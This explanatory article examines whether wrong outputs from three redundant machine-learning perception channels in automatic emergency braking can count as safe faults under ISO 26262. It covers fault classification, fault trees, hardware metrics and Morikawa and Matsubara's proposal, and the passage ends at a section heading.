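# Whether redundant machine-learning components can count as a safe fault under ISO 26262

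## Faults, failures and machine-learning components in a car

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Carmakers and their suppliers use it to decide how carefully they must design, build and check systems whose malfunction could hurt someone, such as electric steering or automatic braking. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in 2011, adapting IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and replaced it with the current edition in 2018. ISO marked the 2018 edition for revision in July 2024, and a working draft of its successor exists.

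Newer braking and driving functions also depend on machine-learning (ML) components, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The usual example is a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images. Such a component can produce a wrong output while running exactly as built, and one obvious remedy is to install several of them. How much this redundancy counts under ISO 26262 depends on a few precisely defined terms.

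ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), which sets the vocabulary, covers hazards that arise from malfunctioning behaviour of safety-related electrical and electronic systems. It covers fire and electric shock only when such a malfunction directly causes them. In *ISO 26262 Part 1* (2023), an online transcription of the full vocabulary, "malfunctioning behaviour" includes both failures and unintended behaviour, judged against the design intent.

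Other readings are narrower. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), on the concept phase, excludes the "nominal performance" of these systems, meaning how well they do their job when they work as designed. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sponsored a worked example that applies the standard to a generic lane-centring system. The example limits functional safety to malfunctions in the electronics and leaves incorrect perception of the surroundings to a separate analysis. A network that overlooks a pedestrian could therefore fit the broad definition but fall outside the narrower practice.

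### From hazards to safety goals

Work under the standard starts with a function of the whole vehicle. In a hazard analysis and risk assessment, engineers list the ways the function could go wrong, place each one in a driving situation, and rate the combination on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, the likelihood of being in that situation, runs from E0 to E4. Controllability runs from C0 (people can generally avoid the harm) to C3 (avoiding it is difficult or impossible).

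A lookup table turns the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (least strict) to D (strictest). The mildest combinations get no ASIL, only the label QM, for ordinary quality management. Outside the zero classes, the result in the table NHTSA reproduces depends only on the sum of the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Each hazard yields a safety goal, a top-level requirement on the vehicle, which inherits the hazard's ASIL. A goal that covers several hazards takes the strictest ASIL among them.

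Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, an open-source ML system that brakes automatically for pedestrians in a simulator, and wrote a complete safety case for its ML component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They found two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian and fail to brake, or it might brake when it should not, which they call ghost braking. A missed pedestrian carries a high risk of death, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it.

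Borg and colleagues gave these ratings in words. For example, if both hazards were rated S3 for severity and E3 for exposure, a missed pedestrian with an attentive driver (controllability C1) would add up to 7 and get ASIL A, while ghost braking (C3) would add up to 9 and get ASIL C. Without an attentive driver, the missed pedestrian would also get ASIL C. NHTSA's analysts found the same effect in lane centring, where the hazards ranged from ASIL B to D with an engaged driver and were all ASIL D without one.

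Two hazards lead to two safety goals, which are to brake when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent and not to brake without cause. This pair is common. The hazard analysis in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) also has one goal for timely braking and another against false detections that would trigger the brakes. SMIRK's top requirement covers both goals by requiring braking "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

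### How a fault becomes a failure

In ISO 26262, "fault", "error" and "failure" name successive steps, and the standard's guidelines, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018), include a clause on the progression. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause an element to fail, where an element may be a system, a component, a hardware part or a software unit. An error is a difference between a computed or measured value and the correct one. A failure is the permanent or temporary end of the intended behaviour because a fault has taken effect.

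Suppose a resistor on the radar's circuit board cracks. The crack is a fault, and it may do no harm for a while. If the radar then gives a distance of 60 metres for a pedestrian who is 30 metres away, that is an error. If the braking function relies on that distance and brakes too late, it has failed, and the car has violated the first safety goal. An error inside the radar may also be a fault at the level of the whole braking system.

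The cracked resistor causes what the standard calls a random hardware failure. Nobody can tell which car will have such a failure or when, but these failures follow a probability distribution, so engineers can predict their rate with reasonable accuracy. The usual unit is the FIT (failures in time), which is one failure per billion hours of operation. If a million cars each contain one part rated at 100 FIT and run for 300 hours a year, about 30 of those parts will fail every year.

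A systematic failure has a deterministic link to its cause. Suppose a programmer wrote the collision-time routine so that it mishandles pedestrians who are standing still. Every car with that software will then fail whenever it approaches someone standing still. Replacing the computer doesn't help, because the new one runs the same program. Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar removes the failure. The standard's vocabulary defines a failure rate only for hardware elements, so the bug has no FIT figure. The standard relies mainly on a disciplined development process to guard against bugs, and the ASIL determines how disciplined that process must be.

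### Wrong answers with nothing broken

An ML component can give a wrong result even when its processor is sound and its code has no mistakes. Engineers collect examples, such as road images in which people have drawn boxes around the pedestrians, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the boxes well enough. The trained network can still fail to detect a pedestrian. A wrong result from an ML component that is running as built is an unintended output.

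The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes several causes of error in machine-learning components. The training data may have gaps, and training favours common cases at the expense of rare ones. The people who labelled the images may have left out bounding boxes or drawn them badly. A network may also learn a coincidental pattern in the data. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Road conditions may also drift away from those in the training set, so that a network trained on clean stop signs struggles with signs in harsh conditions.

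A conventional component has a written specification of what it must do, whereas an ML component's training examples are its specification. Nobody can collect examples of every possible combination of camera image and lidar scan, so this specification is always incomplete. The National Academies conclude that ML perception "will never be perfect" and that designers must plan for its errors.

SMIRK's requirements allow for detection errors and set numerical limits on them. The pedestrian detector may miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and its false positives may not exceed 0.1% per image within 80 metres. A detector with a 5% miss rate therefore meets that part of its specification. The car can still brake in time if the detector misses a pedestrian in one image, because the camera supplies ten images a second. Borg and colleagues also limit repeated misses. In 99% of five-image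 sequences, the detector must miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. These requirements apply to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, which is easier than driving on real streets.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by insurers, drove three models on sale at 25 miles per hour towards a dummy crossing the track, with dim crosswalk lighting or none. Zino's *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* reports that the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 hit the dummy in 84% and 88% of runs, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed when the dummy wore reflective clothing. Misses that vary with the pedestrian's clothing do not look like parts breaking at unpredictable times, though the tests did not examine the software and so cannot prove what went wrong inside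 it.

The motoring association AAA found that pedestrian braking systems avoided 60% of night-time impacts in 2025, up from none in 2019, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*. But the effect of high-visibility clothing at night still ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

Safety engineers call such a weakness a functional insufficiency, a shortcoming in specification or performance that can cause a hazard even though nothing has broken. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers these insufficiencies. Borg and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy ISO 26262 and still be dangerous because it perceives its surroundings too poorly.

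The definitions of fault and failure do not settle how to classify an unintended output. A missed pedestrian is an error, because the computed value differs from the true one. A note in *ISO 26262 Part 1* explains that an error can result from a fault, which leaves room for errors that do not. A failure must result from a fault, which is an abnormal condition. It is unclear whether a gap in the training data counts as abnormal, since every network's training data has gaps.

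### Redundancy and independence

When one part is not reliable enough, engineers add another. ISO 26262 defines redundancy as the existence of means beyond those sufficient for the job. The extra means may be identical copies. A second copy helps against a cracked resistor, because two resistors rarely crack in the same hour, but it is useless against a programming bug, which both copies contain. Engineers therefore also use diversity, which means different solutions to the same requirement, such as two programs written by separate teams, in the hope that they will not fail together. This still has to be checked, since according to a note to the definition, diversity can deal with certain common causes but does not guarantee independence.

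Independence has a mathematical meaning here. Failures are independent if the probability that they occur together equals the product of their separate probabilities:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B) × P(C)

If three components each miss one pedestrian in a hundred, and their misses are independent, all three miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. If they all miss exactly the same pedestrians, this happens one time in a hundred, which is ten thousand times as often, and the second and third components add no protection. The definition also covers software failures, even when nobody has calculated their probability.

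Failures that break the product rule are dependent, and the standard distinguishes two main kinds. In a common cause failure, a single event or root cause directly makes two or more elements fail. For example, water leaks into a compartment and floods both control units inside, or a surge on a shared power supply destroys two microcontrollers. In a cascading failure, the failure of one element causes another to fail, as when a program corrupts memory that a second program uses.

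Some common causes also prevent a comparison between components from detecting the fault. ISO gives the example of two temperature sensors that check each other, with a difference of 5 °C or more counting as a fault. If one cause shifts both readings in the same direction, the difference stays below 5 °C and the system detects no fault. Redundant perception has the same weakness. If every component misses the same pedestrian, their outputs agree as they would on an empty road, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

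### Three channels and two goals

For example, an emergency braking function could have three channels, meaning redundant components that perform the same task. One uses a camera, one uses radar and one uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Each channel has its own sensor and ML component and decides whether a pedestrian is ahead. A voting rule combines the three answers into one decision on whether to brake.

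The design is redundant because any one channel could in principle do the job, and diverse because the sensors measure different things. In SMIRK, by contrast, the radar must first find an object on a collision course before the camera network judges whether it is a pedestrian, so a miss by either one prevents braking.

The hazard analysis gives the function two safety goals, which are to brake whenever needed and not to brake without cause. These goals favor opposite voting rules. If one channel is enough to trigger braking, the car misses a needed braking only when all three channels are wrong, but a false alarm in any one of them brakes the car. If all three channels must agree, a false alarm brakes the car only when all three are wrong, but a miss in any one of them prevents a needed braking.

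Akihisa Morikawa of Witz Corporation and Yutaka Matsubara of Nagoya University proposed a way to credit redundant machine-learning (ML) components under ISO 26262 in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020). They note that an ML output can be wrong even when design and implementation followed a reliable process. The standard lets engineers treat a hardware fault as "safe" if it does not significantly raise the probability of violating a safety goal. Faults that do harm only when three or more independent ones coincide usually qualify.

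Morikawa and Matsubara think wrong outputs from three or more redundant ML components could also count as safe faults, if the components work independently and the probability of failing the safety requirements does not greatly increase. They note that the standard gives no failure-rate figure for this class of fault. Suppose a car fails to brake only if its camera, radar and lidar channels all miss the same pedestrian. May engineers count each channel's mistake as a safe fault under ISO 26262, and if not, what credit does the redundancy deserve?

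## What ISO 26262 requires before a fault counts as safe

Clause 3.130 of the ISO 26262 vocabulary defines a safe fault as one that does not significantly raise the probability of violating a safety goal. A fault can meet this definition even if the part no longer works at all. For example, a burned-out lamp behind the radio's volume knob is a safe fault with respect to emergency braking. The definition gives no figure for "significantly".

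According to one of the three notes that follow the definition, safe faults can occur in both safety-related elements and other elements. The lamp plays no part in braking, but the braking computer can also have safe faults, such as a stuck memory cell that no program uses.

Another note excludes single-point, residual and dual-point faults from being safe faults. A single-point fault violates the safety goal by itself and occurs in an element that no safety mechanism covers. A safety mechanism is a function that detects faults or controls their effects, such as a monitor that rejects impossible sensor readings. A residual fault violates the goal because it gets past such a mechanism. A dual-point fault violates the goal only together with one other independent fault.

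Morikawa and Matsubara base their proposal for ML components on the remaining note. Under that note, multiple-point faults of order higher than two "can be considered" safe unless someone shows that they are relevant in the safety concept, the plan for meeting the safety goals.

This permission saves much work, because a control unit with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of parts and more than 166 million possible triples. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2018), on hardware development, does not require engineers to analyse every combination. They must at least consider those that follow from the technical safety concept, such as a fault in a sensor together with a fault in its monitor. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), automated vehicles need such powerful hardware that many of the standard's detailed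 analysis techniques become very burdensome or impossible.

These classes were designed for hardware. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), a marked-up comparison of the vocabulary's two editions, shows that the 2018 edition added "hardware" to the definition of a dual-point failure, which now results from two independent "hardware faults". Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a guide for users of a safety-analysis program, has the older wording, "faults".

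### Sorting a failure mode

Annex B of Part 5 contains a flow diagram for classifying the faults of a hardware element. Engineers apply it to one failure mode at a time, meaning one way in which a part can fail, such as a wire that breaks or shorts to ground. The classification comes down to five questions:

1. Is the hardware element safety-related? If not, its faults are safe.
2. Could the failure mode violate the safety goal directly if the design had no safety mechanisms? If so, continue with question 3. If not, skip to question 4.
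3. Does a safety mechanism cover it? Without one, it is a single-point fault. With one, whatever escapes the mechanism is a residual fault. Whatever the mechanism catches is a multiple-point fault, because the mechanism would have to fail as well, and question 5 applies to it.
4. Could the failure mode violate the safety goal in combination with other independent faults? If not, it is a safe fault. If so, it is a multiple-point fault.
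5. Does a safety mechanism detect the multiple-point fault in time, or does the driver notice it? If neither happens, the fault is latent.

A note to the diagram repeats that faults of order three or higher may be counted as safe. ISO gives the example of a dangerous fault that two independent safety mechanisms cover. The faulty element and both mechanisms would have to fail, so the fault has order three.

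Annex C expresses the same distinctions as arithmetic. Suppose one failure mode of the radar's processor has a rate of 100 FIT and 20% of these faults are safe, leaving 80 FIT. If half of those could violate the safety goal directly, and a monitor catches 90% of that half, 4 FIT are residual faults. The 36 FIT that the monitor catches and the 40 FIT that could not violate the goal directly are multiple-point faults, 76 FIT in total. If self-tests reveal three quarters of these, 57 FIT are detected and 19 FIT are latent. The safe, residual, detected and latent faults add up to the original 100 FIT.

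A single failure mode can therefore contribute to several classes at once. The class also depends on the safety goal. Suppose a car brakes whenever any one channel reports a pedestrian, and its radar channel gets stuck reporting one. This fault is safe for the goal of braking when needed, because the car will brake, but it is a single-point fault for the goal of not braking without cause, unless a mechanism catches it.

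### Reading the order from a fault tree

Engineers usually find the order with a fault tree. The top event is the violation of the safety goal, and logic gates connect it to the basic events that could cause it, such as the failure of a part. An OR gate fails if any of its inputs fails, and an AND gate fails only if all of them do. In *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019), Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, from BMW and RWTH Aachen University, treat both as special cases of a voting gate, which fails once a set number of its inputs have failed.

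A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if no event can be left out. The number of events in a minimal cut set is the order of the failure.

Suppose a braking function takes its distances from a main radar (R). A monitor (M) checks the readings and switches to a backup radar (B) if they look wrong. To keep the example simple, the monitor can fail only by staying silent. The braking function then receives a wrong distance if the main radar fails and either the monitor or the backup has failed too:

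wrong distance = R and (M or B) = (R and M) or (R and B)

The minimal cut sets are {R, M} and {R, B}. Both contain two events, so the design has order two despite its three components, and none of these faults can count as safe. The set {R, M, B} also causes the top event, but it is not minimal because R and M are enough.

A design needs a different structure to reach order three. Suppose the goal is to avoid braking without cause, and either of two independent monitors can cancel a false radar alarm. The car brakes without cause only if the radar gives a false alarm and both monitors fail. The only minimal cut set is {R, M1, M2}, which matches ISO's example of a fault with two independent safety mechanisms.

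Shared parts can undo this. If both monitors run on the same chip, a fault in the chip disables both, and {R, chip} is a minimal cut set of order two. Ghadhab and colleagues similarly note that running all the redundant paths of an automated driving system on a single driver-assistance computer defeats their purpose.

One of the designs has three copies of the driving function and a voter that overrules any single incorrect copy. The design fails if any two copies fail, so its minimal cut sets include the three pairs of copies but no triple, and classic triple redundancy therefore does not produce faults of order three. A voter failure may even be of order one, meaning that it alone makes the design fail, which helps explain why the voter must meet ASIL D while each copy needs only ASIL B.

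An ordinary fault tree also does not account for the order in which components fail. In the radar example, if the monitor fails first, nothing will detect a later radar fault. If the radar fails first, the monitor switches to the backup, so a later monitor failure does no harm. Ghadhab and colleagues therefore use dynamic fault trees, which include a gate that fails only if its inputs fail in a given order.

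### Latent faults

The broken monitor is the usual example of a latent fault. A latent fault causes no danger by itself, but it can prevent the detection of an unsafe condition (Microchip, *Abbreviations and Definitions*). The car drives normally, no warning light comes on, and the driver has no reason to visit a workshop. Redundancy can also hide faults. *Implementing ISO 26262-5* (Dahl, 2023), a master's thesis written with the truck maker Scania, describes two sensors that measure the same value. If one fails, the other keeps supplying correct readings, and the fault may go unnoticed until the second sensor fails too.

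The danger of a latent fault depends on how long it lasts. ISO suggests assuming that a driver takes the car in for repair after one trip with a red warning light, or after 20 trips with an amber one. For a passenger car, a trip counts as one hour. A fault with no warning may last for the rest of the car's life.

For example, suppose the main radar has a failure rate of 100 FIT. If a broken monitor turns on an amber light, the chance that the radar fails in the next 20 hours is two in a million. If the broken monitor gives no warning for 10,000 hours of driving, the chance that the radar fails in that time is one in a thousand, which is 500 times as high.

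Under ISO 26262, engineers can classify a fault as detected even if the driver is never told about it. For example, when memory with an error-correcting code repairs a flipped bit, they can classify the flipped bit as a detected multiple-point fault.

Latent faults can also weaken a design of order three. If one of the two monitors that cancel false alarms fails undetected, two more faults, in the radar and the remaining monitor, are enough to make the car brake without cause. An engineer who classified the monitor's fault as safe because of its order may not have considered how long it could go unnoticed.

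### Where the standard sets numbers

Part 5 contains three main metrics for random hardware failures. The single-point fault metric (SPFM) is the share of the total failure rate that does not come from single-point or residual faults. The latent fault metric (LFM) takes what remains after removing those faults and gives the share that is not latent. With λ for a failure rate and Σ for a sum over the safety-related hardware, the formulas are:

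SPFM = 1 − Σ(λ single-point + λ residual) / Σλ

LFM = 1 − Σ(λ latent) / Σ(λ − λ single-point − λ residual)

Both are percentages, so they measure how well the safety mechanisms cover the hardware. A design made of unreliable parts can still score well.

The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) measures how often the hardware will violate the safety goal. It is the average probability per hour of a violation over the operating life of the system. Dahl uses this estimate, where T is the operating life:

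PMHF ≈ λ single-point + λ residual + (λ detected × λ latent × T)

The last term covers pairs of faults, in which one part fails unnoticed and then another fails. The estimate has no term for three faults.

The targets depend on the ASIL of the safety goal:

| ASIL | SPFM | LFM | PMHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | none | none |
| B | at least 90% (recommended) | at least 60% (recommended) | below 100 FIT (recommended) |
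| C | at least 97% | at least 80% (recommended) | below 100 FIT |
| D | at least 99% | at least 90% | below 10 FIT |

The percentages come from ISO, which gives the PMHF limits as probabilities of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ per hour. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance Magazine) lists the same limits in FIT and also treats the ASIL B limit as a recommendation. The limits are tight enough that a control unit contributing 3 FIT uses almost a third of the ASIL D limit before any sensors are counted.

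ISO presents the PMHF limits as a way to compare a new design with existing ones, not as a measure of absolute safety. The calculated value can vary considerably with the assumed failure rates. Engineers may also take their targets from a similar, well-trusted design. If a design misses a target, they can still argue that it meets the safety goal by other means.

Dahl works through an example whose safety goal, rated ASIL C, is to prevent a truck from driving off unintentionally. The safety-related parts have a total failure rate of 127 FIT. Single-point and residual faults account for 6.9 FIT, latent faults for 7.4 FIT, and detected multiple-point faults for 76.4 FIT. The SPFM is 94.6%, which misses the 97% target. The LFM of 93.8% and the PMHF of about 7 FIT over a life of 100,000 hours both meet their targets. Pairs of faults contribute less than 1% of the PMHF.

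These classes add up to only about 91 of the 127 FIT. The other 36 FIT are presumably safe faults in safety-related parts. Dahl writes that the total excludes safe faults, but her calculation keeps these 36 FIT and removes only 2 FIT from parts that are not safety-related. The calculation agrees with the standard. In Annex C, the failure rate of a safety-related element is the sum of its single-point, residual, multiple-point and safe faults:

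λ = λ single-point + λ residual + λ multiple-point + λ safe

Safe faults therefore count in the denominator of the SPFM but not in the numerator. Removing the 36 FIT from Dahl's total would lower the SPFM from 94.6% to 92.4%.

This gives engineers an incentive to call faults safe. If Dahl could justify moving 3.1 FIT from the residual class to the safe class, the SPFM would rise to 97.0% and the design would pass. Similarly, calling a latent fault safe raises the LFM. Reclassifying a detected multiple-point fault changes neither metric, because neither counts such faults against the design.

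Under ISO 26262, a reviewer must verify the SPFM calculation, partly to make sure that nobody has improved the SPFM by adding unnecessary hardware that cannot cause single-point or residual faults. Engineers may also leave elements out of the calculation if their faults are only of order three or higher, so that these elements' failure rates no longer improve the SPFM.

### Where it sets none

None of these targets defines when a fault of order three is rare enough to call safe, though ISO does set figures for pairs of faults. Instead of calculating the PMHF, engineers may evaluate each cause of a violation separately, and can then dismiss a dual-point failure as implausible.

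For an ASIL D goal, developers must show that safety mechanisms reveal at least 90% of the potentially latent faults in both parts, and that neither fault stays latent for longer than a specified time. If they cannot show both, each part must meet limits on its failure rate and coverage. Otherwise, the probability of the two faults occurring together must be no more than about 10⁻¹¹ per hour under the standard targets.

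There is no such test for three faults. Engineers can disregard the combination based on the number of faults alone, without estimating how often any part fails. Morikawa and Matsubara are right about this gap, but the number of faults is only a shortcut for judging whether a fault meets the definition of a safe fault.

ISO expects the shortcut to work in most cases, because multiple-point failures of an order above two usually contribute very little. It says a design may need a second safety mechanism to reach its target if the failure rate is very high or if the mechanisms miss too many faults (poor diagnostic coverage). Engineers who want to use the shortcut therefore need some idea of the failure rates, even though the standard sets no limit for them.

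### What the permission covers

The term "safe fault" applies to each fault individually, not to three faults occurring together. If the radar gives a false alarm while both monitors are broken, the car brakes without cause and violates its safety goal. ISO calls this a multiple-point failure, and such a failure is never safe. Each of the three faults may still be a safe fault, because it violates the safety goal only if the other two also occur.

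Morikawa and Matsubara blur this distinction when they write that three or more independent faults are "considered as a safe fault" and need no safety measures. In ISO's own example, the fault has order three only because two safety mechanisms cover it. If engineers removed one mechanism on the grounds that safe faults need no measures, the order would drop to two and the fault would no longer be safe.

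The rule allows engineers to treat such faults as safe, but with an exception. The vocabulary uses the words "can be considered". Annex C is firmer and has them "considered as safe faults", but it keeps the exception for faults that are relevant in the technical safety concept. Notes elsewhere in Part 5 explain that the exception applies when the technical safety concept is based on redundant safety mechanisms, in which case engineers have to include failures of an order higher than two in their analysis. Ghadhab and colleagues cite this as a reason to analyse such failures in automated driving, where most analyses under the standard go no further than pairs of faults.

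This can be reconciled with Annex B, where a fault with two independent safety mechanisms can be safe, if the exception depends on whether the safety argument relies on both mechanisms. If one monitor is enough to meet the target and the car has a second, the engineers can treat the combination of three faults as negligible. If the design meets its target only with both monitors, the combination is relevant and they have to analyse it.

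The notes refer to redundant safety mechanisms, which may not describe a camera, radar and lidar that all perform the same task. But a braking function that relies on all three to meet its safety goal depends on redundancy in the same way. Suppose the car brakes whenever any one of these channels detects a pedestrian, and the channels share no parts. The fault tree for a missed pedestrian then contains only one combination of failures, {camera, radar, lidar}. If the engineers leave it out because its order is three, the tree is empty, and the calculated probability that the channels miss a pedestrian is zero.

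## The case for: treating wrong outputs as component failures

In August 2020, Morikawa and Matsubara proposed extending the safe-fault rule to ML components in a draft technical paper on "statistical machine learning", a term that includes deep learning. The paper describes five safety concepts, ways to build or develop a system with an ML component so that it can meet a functional safety standard. Redundancy is one of the five, but Morikawa and Matsubara have reservations about it.

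### Origins in TIGARS and SEAMS

The paper came out of two research projects. In one, TIGARS, British and Japanese researchers looked for gaps in the methods for showing that autonomous road vehicles are safe. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, led the project with funding from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme and the UK's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, according to Adelard's *TIGARS*. Matsubara and two Witz staff members contributed to the project's technical notes, which Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues published as *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020).

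The SEAMS project (Safety Engineering for Automotive ML-controlled System), which Witz and Nagoya University ran with a Japanese government subsidy, dealt more directly with ISO 26262. According to Witz's final report on the project, *自律的自動運転の実現を支える人工知能搭載システムの安全性立証技術の研究開発* (2020), ISO 26262 does not accept systems that contain AI, and no such product had yet complied with a functional safety standard. Carmakers were trying to prove safety with statistics from more than ten billion kilometres of driving, and could not estimate the cost.

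Witz concluded that anyone using a technology that a standard does not accept must justify it by a method that the standard does accept. Morikawa and Matsubara follow the same strategy in their 2020 proposal, where they ask whether ML components could satisfy a rule that engineers already apply to hardware.

SEAMS also produced a guideline called Safety-AI. In a one-page summary with the same title as the final report, Witz says the guideline suits any industry and gives examples including automatic emergency braking under ISO 26262. The certification company SGS Japan reviewed the work several times. In the 2018 financial year, it found the safety design around the AI mostly sound but asked for a stricter definition of the whole system and a stricter hazard analysis. The team then wrote a safety concept for a driverless shuttle on a closed road. SGS confirmed that the approach was heading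 in the right direction, but this general approval does not settle whether a missed pedestrian can be a safe fault.

### The five safety concepts

The first two concepts concern the architecture of the system, and the other three concern the ML component and the evidence for it:

1. Monitoring: an additional system watches over the ML component.
2. Redundancy: three or more ML components perform the same task, so that a wrong output from one of them does not violate the safety requirement.
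3. Explainable development: developers follow Automotive SPICE, a process model for car software, and use techniques that help to explain why a trained model gives a particular output.
4. Quantitative evaluation: engineers measure the spread of the component's outputs and calculate the probability of a dangerous one, using a formula for safety sensors.
5. Proven in use: developers rely on a long record of operation as evidence that the component is safe enough.

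A record of use applies only to the exact product that was used. Morikawa and Matsubara note that the software binary and the processor must stay the same, for a year or longer under IEC 61508. A developer who retrains a network after six months to correct its mistakes therefore has to start the record again.

### The conditions for redundancy

Three copies of one network would not satisfy the redundancy concept. Morikawa and Matsubara set four conditions:

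- At least three ML components perform the task, and their designs differ.
- The components run on elements that are sufficiently independent of one another.
- Each component detects its own faults and stops its output when it finds one.
- The components differ in their inputs, or in their model, training data and development team.

Order three requires three components and a voting rule under which the system goes wrong only if all three are wrong.

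ISO 26262 defines independence as the absence of dependent failures that could lead to the violation of a safety requirement. Two channels can therefore share a part that has no bearing on the requirement and still be independent. If the camera and lidar channels write their records to the same storage chip but don't need it to detect pedestrians, sharing the chip does not make them dependent for braking, though sharing a power supply would.

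Self-checks deal with ordinary faults. For example, if the radar channel detects that its memory is corrupted, it shuts off instead of reporting distances that may be wrong. But such a self-check cannot catch a missed pedestrian when the hardware and code are sound, so the other channels have to protect against unintended outputs. While the radar channel is off, the car fails to brake if the camera and lidar both miss a pedestrian, so the order drops to two until someone repairs the radar.

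Comparing redundant channels gives weaker protection for machine-learning components than for ordinary processors. ISO gives the example of two processors in lockstep, which run the same program while the system compares their outputs in every cycle. The comparison misses an error only if both processors fail in exactly the same way. Pedestrian detectors with yes-or-no outputs can produce the same wrong output for different reasons, such as glare in the camera and a dark coat for the lidar.

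The requirement for different designs has a precedent in ISO 26262, which lists "diverse software design" among its mechanisms for detecting software errors. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), this mechanism also works for ML components, which can use different kinds of model and different training data. Morikawa and Matsubara add that different teams can develop the components, and they give different inputs as an alternative.

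For the redundancy concept to work, they also need diversity to make joint errors so rare that engineers can leave them out of the analysis. In the standard's list, diversity has the smaller role of helping to reveal errors, since two programs that give contradictory answers cannot both be right.

The "or" in the last condition makes it fairly easy to meet. Three teams could train three kinds of network on three sets of images and connect all of them to the same camera. This design has diversity of model, data and team, but at night every network receives the same dark image. The SEAMS project, which Witz worked on, lists the weather and the time of day among the factors that can cause an AI component to make detection errors. The design might therefore meet the diversity condition but fail the independence condition.

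### From a missed pedestrian to a safe fault

The argument for the classification has four steps:

1. An unintended output counts as a failure of the ML component that produced it.
2. ISO 26262 allows engineers to class independent faults of order three or higher as safe.
3. The standard demands no failure rate for faults in this class.
4. Unintended outputs from three or more ML components may therefore belong to the class, if the components are independent and the probability of failing the safety requirement is "not highly increased".

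Morikawa and Matsubara simply equate an ML component's failures with its false positives and false negatives. The standard's definitions don't settle whether this is correct, because a failure must come from a fault. But under a note in ISO's vocabulary, an error in a subsystem can be a fault for the whole system. The camera channel's false report of an empty road could then count as a fault of the braking system, without anyone having to decide whether a gap in the training data is an abnormal condition.

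A weakness of this reading is that a system-level fault must still be abnormal. SMIRK's designers expected their detector to miss up to 7% of nearby pedestrians, and a miss that the specification allows for is hard to call abnormal.

The wording of the safe-fault rule gives the proposal some support. ISO 26262 restricts single-point and residual faults to hardware, but its definitions of a safe fault and a multiple-point fault refer only to a "fault". Taken alone, these two definitions could include a wrong output from software. However, a multiple-point fault is one that could lead to a multiple-point failure, which by definition requires several independent hardware faults. That requirement gives critics an obvious basis for objecting that the rule does not extend to ML components.

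The safe-fault class is attractive because it requires no failure rate. ML components have no FIT figures, which engineers would need for the calculations if unintended outputs were classified as single-point or dual-point faults.

### Software failures can be independent

The strongest textual support for the proposal is a note to clause 3.79 of the vocabulary, which defines independent failures. According to the note, these can include software failures "even if their probability of failure is not calculated".

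This note allows engineers to argue that programs are independent without using the product rule. They might show, for example, that two teams wrote their programs from separate designs and that neither program can corrupt the other's memory. Without the note, a critic could object that independence has no meaning for software, because the product rule multiplies probabilities and ISO 26262 normally assigns none to a program. Morikawa and Matsubara need the same permission for ML components, which are also software.

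ISO 26262's definition of a proven-in-use argument also leaves room for speaking of failure probabilities in software. It refers to the probability of "any failure" of a product that could impair a safety goal, and the product may be any element, including a software unit.

ML developers are in a better position than the note implies, because they can test for independence directly. For example, if one detector misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test and another misses 200, they would both miss about two of the same pedestrians if their misses were independent (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02). If the developers find 40 joint misses, the detectors are not independent on that test, however different their designs.

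The note allows that software failures can be independent, but engineers still have to show that they are. It does not mention safe faults, so it supports only the part of the argument about independence.

### Reservations about error rates

Morikawa and Matsubara consider the safe-fault rule acceptable for hardware because each hardware element in a safety-critical system should have a very low failure rate. They leave open whether ML components can reach similarly low rates of false positives and false negatives.

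If three hardware channels each have a failure rate of 100 FIT and one has failed, the chance that both of the others fail in the next hour is one in a hundred trillion (10⁻⁷ × 10⁻⁷). If three ML channels, using camera, radar and lidar, each miss one pedestrian in a hundred independently, and the camera has missed a pedestrian, the chance that the other two miss the same one is one in ten thousand. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is per hour of driving and the second is per pedestrian, but they differ by a factor of ten billion. A rule that is harmless for the hardware may therefore not be harmless when applied to ML components.

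The condition that the probability is "not highly increased" should exclude such cases, but, like the standard's "significantly", it has no threshold. Engineers have no specific failure-rate target to meet, but they still need a rough estimate of how often the channels are wrong together.

SEAMS developed a tool, "Fuzzing for AI", that could help with this. It tests an object detector on simulated driving scenes in which the correct answer is known, adding noise if required. Witz ran 1,024 tests with it and put its speed at about 3,600 tests an hour, compared with 35 by hand. If three image-based detectors each missed one pedestrian in a hundred independently, they would all miss the same one once in a million tests. Running a million tests would take about 280 hours and reveal one joint miss on average. A reliable estimate would require several times as many tests, and errors in a simulator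 may not match errors on the road.

### The cost of three channels
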